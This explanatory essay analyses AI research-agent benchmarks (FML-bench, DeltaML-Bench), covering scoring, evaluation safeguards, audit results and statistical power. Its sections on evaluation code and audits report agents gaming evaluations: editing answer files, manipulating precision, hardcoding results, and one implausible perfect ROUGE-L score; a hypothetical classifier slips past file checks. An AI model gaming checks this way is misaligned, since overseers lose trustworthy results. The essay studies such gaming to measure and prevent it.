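defence score = 2 × accuracy × resistance ÷ (accuracy + resistance)

A classifier that guesses among ten digits has an accuracy of 10%. Even with perfect resistance, it scores only 0.18, so ignoring the images does not produce a high score.

### Protecting the evaluation code

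An agent could get all of these scores without doing anything dishonest, but it can also produce a number that doesn't come from the experiment it was supposed to run. Moukpe and colleagues mention tests on RE-Bench in which agents changed the files containing the correct answers or manipulated numerical precision.

The first version of FML-bench protected its evaluation files differently for each agent. The AI Scientist had instructions not to change them, and the framework restored the original files before each evaluation, so the result didn't depend on the agent following the instructions. AIDE could edit only one file, which never contained the evaluation code. For Claude Code, Zou and colleagues removed permission to write to the files and blocked the commands that could restore that permission.

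In May, the group replaced these measures with the list of editable files and three safeguards that apply to every agent:

- A program scans each change for dangerous system commands before it runs.
- Experiments run in isolation and can't rewrite the repository's version history.
- After each experiment, the framework checks that every protected file is intact. If not, it undoes the change and records a violation.

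Zou and colleagues write that this makes it "architecturally impossible" for an agent to tamper with the evaluation code or the correct answers. That may be true, but the score also depends on code that the agent must be able to edit. A classifier that inverts its answers on the coloured digits would leave every protected file untouched and pass all of these checks. File protection therefore addresses only part of the problem of specification gaming.

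### What the audit of DeltaML-Bench found

DeltaML-Bench needs stronger checks because the agent supplies the `evaluate()` function. A program searches the code for hardcoded results, numbers that match the reported score, and error handling that falls back on a prepared answer. If it finds any of these, the score is zero. Other checks compare the reported score with the training logs, look at file timestamps, and test whether the agent copied a log from a template. A language model also reads the solution, and the result is invalid if the model is more than 70% confident that the agent cheated.

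Moukpe and colleagues tested two language models in two scaffolds. One is a standard scaffold adapted from RE-Bench. The other, ARG, is their own design, which explores several solutions in parallel and reflects on failures. The audit flagged these shares of runs:

| Model and scaffold | Four six-hour runs per task | Two twelve-hour runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, standard | 33.3% | 47.9% |
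| GPT-5, standard | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5, ARG | 0% | 0% |

In the twelve-hour runs with the standard scaffold, the audit flagged 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs, about twice the 22.9% that succeeded. A benchmark with the same scoring function but no audit could have counted many of the flagged runs as improvements. Gaming was also spread across the subject areas. In the six-hour runs, the share of Claude's runs that the audit flagged ranged from 25% on time series to 35% on computer vision, except on the single language task, where it flagged all four. Both models date from 2025, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current agents.

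Moukpe and colleagues warn against taking the increase from 33.3% to 47.9% as a sign that agents cheat when they have more time to get stuck. Their reasons are that GPT-5's rate hardly changed and that they didn't check whether gaming followed a series of failed attempts.

They also say that they haven't estimated how often the audit is wrong. Its two kinds of error affect the result in opposite directions:

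flagged share = gamed share × detection rate + honest share × false alarm rate

Language-model judges can flag honest work by mistake, as they did in MLE-bench. The audit flagged no runs with the ARG scaffold, which is some evidence that false alarms were rare. The schedule included 576 of these runs, and an audit that often flagged honest agents would have flagged at least a few of them. The standard scaffold could still produce honest code that looks more suspicious than ARG's.

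Missed cases are harder to rule out. If the audit had no false alarms and detected 70% of gamed runs, the true gaming rate for Claude in the six-hour runs would be 48% instead of 33%. The zeros for ARG could reflect either no gaming or a kind of gaming that the audit can't detect. The same group designed the scaffold and the audit, so an independent replication would be more useful than another run of the same experiment. Moukpe and colleagues say the result doesn't show that ARG prevents gaming, and they didn't test which of its parts might matter.

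Measuring the audit's error rates would be fairly easy. The makers could collect honest solutions, write fake ones of different kinds, and count how many of each the audit flags. They could also depend less on the audit by retraining the agent's model on a clean machine and scoring it with code the agent never touches, which would make invented numbers useless.

### Methods that somebody has already invented

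An agent may honestly achieve a real improvement without adding anything to what researchers know. DomainBed already includes IRM, and the 2019 paper that introduced IRM used the coloured digits as a test case. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, IRM scores 35 points more than ERM on the reversed colours when they pick both methods' settings on images like the test ones. An agent could therefore get most of the way to the ceiling by copying IRM's penalty into the ERM class. Two other methods in the repository also beat ERM by at least ten points on the reversed colours.

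On average, the agents in May didn't reach the 65.2% that IRM achieved in that comparison. The setups differ, so this doesn't show that they copied IRM poorly or never tried to. But even the best average gain on this task was smaller than the gain available from the repository's own files.

Fairlearn, a library for training classifiers under fairness constraints, is a similar case. Its baseline in FML-bench is logistic regression without any of those constraints, so an agent can make large gains by using the library for its intended purpose.

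Models may also have learned better methods from their training data. The baselines for four of the 18 tasks (Synaptic Intelligence, Prototypical Networks, iCaRL and FedAvg) all date from 2017, and researchers have published much follow-up work since. Zou and colleagues removed literature searches from all six agents, but that didn't remove what GPT-5.4, the language model in those experiments, had already learned.

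Contamination usually means that a model has seen the answers to a test. Moukpe and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Prathifkumar and colleagues, who argue that scores on SWE-bench Verified may partly come from memory. OpenAI later found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes. There is much less evidence about research tasks. Neither the FML-bench papers nor Moukpe and colleagues report a contamination test, and Moukpe and colleagues say they don't assess novelty. Their tasks come from papers published after January 2024, which leaves less follow-up work for a model to remember, but this advantage shrinks with each new generation of models.

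The compression experiments by Bertran and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. In one, an agent developed a small language model with about 30 changes from the default settings. Another agent could match that model's performance from a 16-token description that named changes such as the Muon optimizer, the squared-ReLU activation and a larger batch size. The short description was enough because it named techniques the agent's underlying model had already learned. When the description shrank to eight tokens and lost some of these items, performance dropped sharply. The winning strategy was a well-chosen combination of existing techniques, which is useful engineering and perhaps also what most human researchers would have tried.

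This suggests a rough check for novelty. If a fresh agent can match a result when given only the names of a few known techniques, the gain probably comes from those techniques. If it can't, the method may be new, or the original gain may have been specific to the validation data. A second attempt with a full page of explanation, still without the validation data, could help distinguish these cases, because the explanation should let the agent reproduce the gain from a new method but not one from overfitting. Researchers would need to test the check on methods that experts agree are new before relying on it.

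A more direct remedy is to run every suitable method in the repository and make the best one the baseline that the agent must beat. For DomainBed, running 30 methods once, at 40 minutes each, would take 20 hours on a graphics processor. Tuning each method would take several times longer, but the May experiment already used about 530 hours per task. An agent could still borrow an idea from a paper whose code isn't in the repository, so a specialist would have to compare the winning code with the literature to support a claim of novelty. This check is needed only for the few results that beat the baseline.

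## What do more tasks add to the conclusions?

A larger benchmark should make findings about agents firmer, because an average over many tasks depends less on luck, and more general, because the tasks cover more kinds of problem. A standard formula shows how the uncertainty of an average depends on the number of tasks:

standard error = √((variance between tasks + variance between runs ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks)

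The standard error is roughly how far the measured average is likely to be from the average that unlimited tasks and repeats would give. Adding tasks reduces the error from both differences between tasks and variation between runs of the same task, while repeating runs reduces only the error from variation between runs. In theory, a run on a new task therefore reduces the standard error more than another run on an old one, but halving it takes four times as many tasks.

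The formula assumes that the tasks are unrelated and that nothing else about the experiment changes as the benchmark grows. FML-bench and its main findings both changed a great deal between the first version and May 2026.

### From broad exploration to a greedy agent

In October 2025, Zou and colleagues concluded that agents do best when they explore broadly. The AI Scientist, which tests many separate ideas, led on most of the eight tasks. In the February revision, with both agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the AI Scientist came first on four of the tasks and AIDE on two.

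Exploration diversity measures how varied an agent's code is. The model GraphCodeBERT turns each version of the agent's program into a list of numbers, so that programs with a similar structure get similar numbers. Exploration diversity is the average distance of these lists from their midpoint. On the forgetting task, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96.

That correlation rests on five points, one for each combination of agent and language model. Claude Code is at the low end, with two steps in its best attempt, and The AI Scientist on Gemini is at the high end, with all 100. An agent that stops after two steps has little chance to explore or improve, so the correlation may partly reflect persistence. In the February revision, whose p-values match 15 attempts per task, the correlation was 0.84. It was also clearly positive for data efficiency (0.63), but slightly negative for causality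 (−0.20) and privacy (−0.13).

In May 2026, Zou and colleagues ran six agents three times on each of 18 tasks, or 324 runs in total. The same measure of diversity, now called exploration spread, had a correlation of only 0.094 with improvement (p = 0.091, not significant at the usual 5% level). The two best agents had almost the same average but very different strategies. The second version of The AI Scientist (0.193) searches a tree in four stages and keeps a journal of its experiments, while Autoresearch (0.192) greedily keeps only the changes that raise its validation score. The first version of The AI Scientist, which had explored broadly in October, tied for last with AIRA at 0.132.

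It would be natural to conclude that the extra tasks corrected an early mistake. But the per-task results can be averaged separately for the original eight problems and the ten new tasks:

| Agent | All 18 tasks | Original eight | Ten new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, second version | 0.193 | 0.223 | 0.169 |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.224 | 0.166 |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.206 | 0.155 |
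| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.145 | 0.156 |
| The AI Scientist, first version | 0.132 | 0.102 | 0.156 |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 0.098 | 0.159 |

On the original eight tasks alone, the first version of The AI Scientist scored half as much as AIDE, so the ranking would have reversed even without the new tasks. The agents score almost the same on the new tasks.

Several other things changed between the two experiments:

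- Language model: the first version used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. In May, every agent ran on GPT-5.4.
- Tools: the agents used to edit code in their own ways, but now share one editor.
- Steps: AIDE had completed 54% to 69% of its steps, depending on the model, and Claude Code 7%. In May, every agent used all 100.
- Scoring: the best of three test results gave way to an average of three runs, with the code in each selected by validation score.
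- Ranking: Zou and colleagues first counted first places, and later averaged the size of the gains.
- Competitors: Claude Code dropped out and four other agents joined.

Any of these could have affected the result. In the February revision, switching The AI Scientist from GPT-5 to Gemini raised its accuracy on the forgetting task from 0.428 to 0.781. On the privacy task, The AI Scientist on GPT-5 had brought the attack's score to 0.491, close to the ideal of 0.5, but in May the same agent on GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing in any of its three runs. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to know less about privacy than GPT-5, so the shared editor, the stricter selection or the automatic check on accuracy seems a more likely cause. The privacy task alone accounts for 63% of AIDE's lead over the first version of The AI Scientist on the original eight problems.

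### Did diversity stop mattering?

The old and new correlations don't measure quite the same thing. In the first version, Zou and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, but in May they pooled the runs from all 18 tasks. Some repositories may produce widely spread code but small gains, while others do the reverse, so pooling them could hide a link between spread and gains that exists within each task. Repeating the original analysis would be a fairer test, and the 18 runs per task in May are enough to do it.

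The pooled result also makes a strong correlation very unlikely, but a weak one is still possible. Even if all 324 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.094 would run from about −0.02 to 0.20.

The positive findings from May need similar caution. Zou and colleagues compared 12 measures of the agents' behaviour with their final scores, and four passed the 5% significance threshold. A standard correction for 12 tests (Bonferroni's) lowers the threshold to about 0.4%, which only two measures pass. These are how soon an agent first beats the baseline and its best validation score so far, averaged over the run. The second measure partly overlaps with the final score by definition.

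The two that fail are the tendencies of better runs to move further from the original code (correlation 0.115, p = 0.039) and to vary it in fewer directions (−0.140, p = 0.011). Both correlations are weak, each explaining about 1% to 2% of the variation in rank. When Zou and colleagues split the tasks in half by how readily gains came, neither correlation was significant in either half. More runs of the same kind would help settle whether they are real.

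### Averaging accuracies and errors

An average over more tasks also depends on how its makers convert each gain to a common scale. FML-bench and DeltaML-Bench use these formulas:

FML-bench: max(0, gain ÷ |best possible value − worst possible value|)

DeltaML-Bench: max(0, 100 × gain ÷ baseline's score)

Two tasks from FML-bench show how much the choice of formula can matter. In the Solo-learn task, which involves learning image features, the baseline's accuracy is 0.490. In the AIF360 fairness task, the baseline's gap between groups is 0.240, and lower is better. Both metrics range from 0 to 1, so the first formula leaves the gains unchanged.

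| | OpenEvolve | Autoresearch |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 0.093 | 0.003 |
| Reduction in the fairness gap | 0.156 | 0.218 |
| Average, FML-bench formula | **0.12** | 0.11 |
| Accuracy gain as a percentage of the baseline | 19% | 0.6% |
| Fairness gain as a percentage of the baseline | 65% | 91% |
| Average, DeltaML-Bench formula | 42% | **46%** |

OpenEvolve scores higher by the first formula and Autoresearch by the second. Dividing by the baseline gives a fairness gain about twice the weight of an equal accuracy gain, because the fairness baseline (0.240) is about half the accuracy baseline (0.490). Neither formula is wrong, but each has odd consequences. As a percentage of the baseline, a perfect score on Office-Home would be only a 16% improvement, because the baseline is 0.863. On the USB task, where the baseline is 0.079, raising accuracy to 0.158 would be a 100% improvement.

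Adding tasks can make a ranking depend less on the arbitrary choice of formula. If we apply the percentage formula to all 18 tasks, the agents' averages range from 28% to 45%, and their order matches the published ranking.

The FML-bench average already mixes the two formulas. For the three tasks with no worst possible value (treatment effects, causal graphs and unlearning), Zou and colleagues use the baseline instead. Since the best possible value is zero, the formula then becomes:

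gain ÷ |0 − baseline's score| = gain ÷ baseline's score

This is the percentage formula without the factor of 100. These scores cannot exceed 1, because none of the three metrics can fall below zero, although Zou and colleagues describe the scores as having no upper limit. By comparison, completely closing the gap on the AIF360 task earns only 0.240.

Unlearning alone accounts for between 26% and 41% of each agent's total over the 18 tasks. Without it, Autoresearch moves just ahead of the second version of The AI Scientist, and AIRA moves just ahead of the first version.

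One way around the problem of scale is to count wins. Zou and colleagues also report how often each agent beats each of the others on a task, regardless of the margin. In their comparison of seven agents, OpenEvolve wins 52.8% of the time and AIDE 49.4%, although AIDE has the higher average improvement. The first version of The AI Scientist wins 40.4% and AIRA only 28.4%, although their averages are equal. Tiny and large gains count equally in a win rate, so it is best to report the average improvement as well. The scale used for Scientist World, which depends on what other AI models achieved, has a similar limitation.

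### What 48 tasks show, and what five of them supply

Moukpe and colleagues tested fewer agents on more tasks. They compared a standard scaffold with ARG, their own search-based scaffold, and counted a run as a success if it beat the published baseline.

| Model and scaffold | Success, four six-hour runs | Success, two twelve-hour runs | Average improvement, six-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, standard | 9.4% | 15.6% | 2.6% |
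| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% | 49.0% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, standard | 24.5% | 22.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% | 19.8% | 6.2% |

The number of tasks makes the result for GPT-5 fairly convincing. In the six-hour runs, ARG raised GPT-5's success rate on 28 tasks, lowered it on two and made no difference on 18. The average increase was 24.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about five. If there had been only eight tasks and the results had varied as much between them, the standard error would have been about 12, and the same increase would have been borderline statistically significant.

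The evidence on the size of the gains is much weaker, because a few tasks dominate the average. Depending on the model, scaffold and time limit, the five highest-scoring tasks accounted for between 58.0% and 97.8% of all improvement. For GPT-5 in the six-hour runs, their share was 97.8% with the standard scaffold and 69.1% with ARG. The average improvement with ARG was 10.3%, but the median task improved by only about 0.6%, so the typical gain on a new repository would probably be below 10%.

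A single run accounts for more than half of GPT-5's average improvement across tasks with the standard scaffold. Without that run, the average would fall from 2.6% to 1.2%. The run was on a news summarization task, where GPT-5 averaged an improvement of 66%. Only one of its four runs on the task beat the baseline, so that run must have improved the score by 265%. This would raise the score from the baseline of 27.4 to the maximum of 100 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a summary matches a reference. A real summarizer would not reproduce all the reference summaries word for word, so the code probably had access to them or calculated the score incorrectly. The audit did not flag any of GPT-5's runs on this task.

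This result distorted the average even with 47 other tasks included. A median would have been unaffected, and capping each task's score would have reduced its effect. Success rates are less sensitive to extreme values, but they have problems too. On an industrial inspection task, the audit flagged all four of Claude's six-hour runs with the standard scaffold, but Moukpe and colleagues' detailed results list all four as successes.

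Improvement on FML-bench is also concentrated in a few tasks, although its scoring scale doesn't allow such extreme scores. Each agent's five best tasks account for between 69% and 84% of its total improvement. If all 18 tasks contributed equally, five would account for 28%.

### When repeats are worth more than tasks

In the May version of FML-bench, the second version of The AI Scientist leads Autoresearch by 0.001. The standard error of that difference is about 0.017, estimated from how much results varied between the three runs of each task. The forgetting task accounts for 63% of this variance. The AI Scientist averaged a gain of 0.349 on that task, with a standard deviation of 0.339.

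Nine more runs of each agent on the forgetting task would reduce the standard error to about 0.012. Zou and colleagues would need about 16 new tasks, as noisy as the current ones, to get the same precision. At three runs per agent, that is 96 runs instead of 18, plus the work of building the tasks. This calculation includes only variation between runs, so the repeats would make the result for these 18 tasks more precise but wouldn't show whether it holds on others. But where most of the noise comes from one or two tasks, repeating those first takes far fewer runs than adding new tasks.

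Claims about a single task also require repeated runs. On the coloured digits task, three agents averaged gains between 0.231 and 0.245, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Three runs are too few to tell which agent is best at this task, and adding tasks on other subjects wouldn't help.

### New tasks as a test of an old pattern

The strongest reason to add tasks is to test patterns found on the old ones. To explain why Autoresearch, a greedy agent, did so well, Zou and colleagues calculated an "opportunity density" for each task, which is high if the agents found large gains without moving far from the original code. Autoresearch came first on the nine densest tasks, with an average of 0.349, but did poorly on the nine sparsest, with 0.035. The researchers' explanation is that a greedy agent improves quickly where many changes help, but gets stuck where most fail because it discards any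 change that doesn't bring an immediate improvement.

Each half contains four of the original problems and five of the new tasks, so we can check whether the pattern appears in both sets. On the dense tasks, Autoresearch ranks first among the six agents on both the four original problems (0.404) and the five new ones (0.305). On the sparse tasks, it ranks fifth on the original four and ties with AIRA for last on the new five. The ten new tasks provide little evidence about which agent is best overall, but they support the narrower finding that Autoresearch does well on dense tasks and poorly on sparse ones.

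The support is limited because Zou and colleagues calculated opportunity density from the same runs they wanted to explain. The measure also depends on the size of the gains, so tasks with little room for improvement tend to count as sparse. OpenOOD, for example, has a baseline of 0.930, so the maximum gain is 0.07. A low density on such a task could mean that good changes are rare or that the baseline is already strong.

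Zou and colleagues used the pattern to design a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch. It starts with a greedy search, but if its best validation score rises by an average of no more than 0.0005 per step over 50 steps, it switches to developing up to three branches in turn. AdaptiveSearch averaged 0.208 on the 18 tasks, ahead of the second version of The AI Scientist at 0.193.

This isn't an independent test, because the idea for AdaptiveSearch came from results on the same 18 tasks. The agent also uses a constant for each task, the furthest any agent had moved from the original code, which Zou and colleagues took from the earlier 324 runs. On a new repository, it would need another way to set that constant.

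The lead of 0.015 is also about one standard error. If the gap between AdaptiveSearch and the runner-up varies from task to task about as much as the gap between the two previous leaders did, a lead of this size would reach two standard errors only with around 75 tasks. But even ten new tasks would show whether the switching rule works on problems that played no part in its design, if Zou and colleagues fixed the agent's design first and set the constant without any earlier runs.

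### Related tasks, unsolved tasks and other models

New tasks add less if they resemble the old ones. Among the eight time-series tasks in DeltaML-Bench, three involve forecasting the same dataset, ETTh1. An agent that handles its format well has an advantage on all three. A rough correction for this is:

effective number of tasks = number of tasks ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation)

If 48 tasks came in groups of three, and results within each group had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 24 unrelated tasks. The real correlation is unknown, but this is a reason to treat DeltaML-Bench's comparisons between subject areas with care. GPT-5 with ARG succeeded in 40.6% of six-hour runs on time series, compared with 18.8% for Claude. Moukpe and colleagues describe this as a difference between the models, but it is based on only eight tasks, some of them closely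 related. The single language task can't support a conclusion about language research.

A task also has to separate the agents. On the Fairlearn task, the maximum possible improvement is 0.173, and all six agents in the May version of FML-bench averaged at least 0.152, so more tasks like it would add little to the ranking. The Opacus baseline trains a classifier under a strict privacy limit. Three of the six agents never improved on it, but Autoresearch gained 0.054. Tasks like Opacus are more useful because a better agent could stand out on them.

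DeltaML-Bench has seven tasks on which none of the 24 runs beat the baseline. These tasks contributed nothing to the comparison of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, two models from 2025, but they could be the most informative for agents at the end of 2026. Somebody would first have to check that the baseline can be beaten, since when every agent fails, a faulty task looks the same as a hard one.

Some questions are better answered by testing more language models than by adding tasks. ARG more than tripled GPT-5's success rate under both time limits, but it slightly lowered Claude's in the twelve-hour runs. Testing a third and fourth model would do far more than adding a 49th task to clarify whether ARG helps agents in general. The same is true of FML-bench, whose main experiment ran all six agents on GPT-5.4. Zou and colleagues also ran Autoresearch on two other models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced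 the highest average, but they didn't compare all six agents on those models, so it is unclear whether a greedy agent would still match a tree search if both ran on Gemini.
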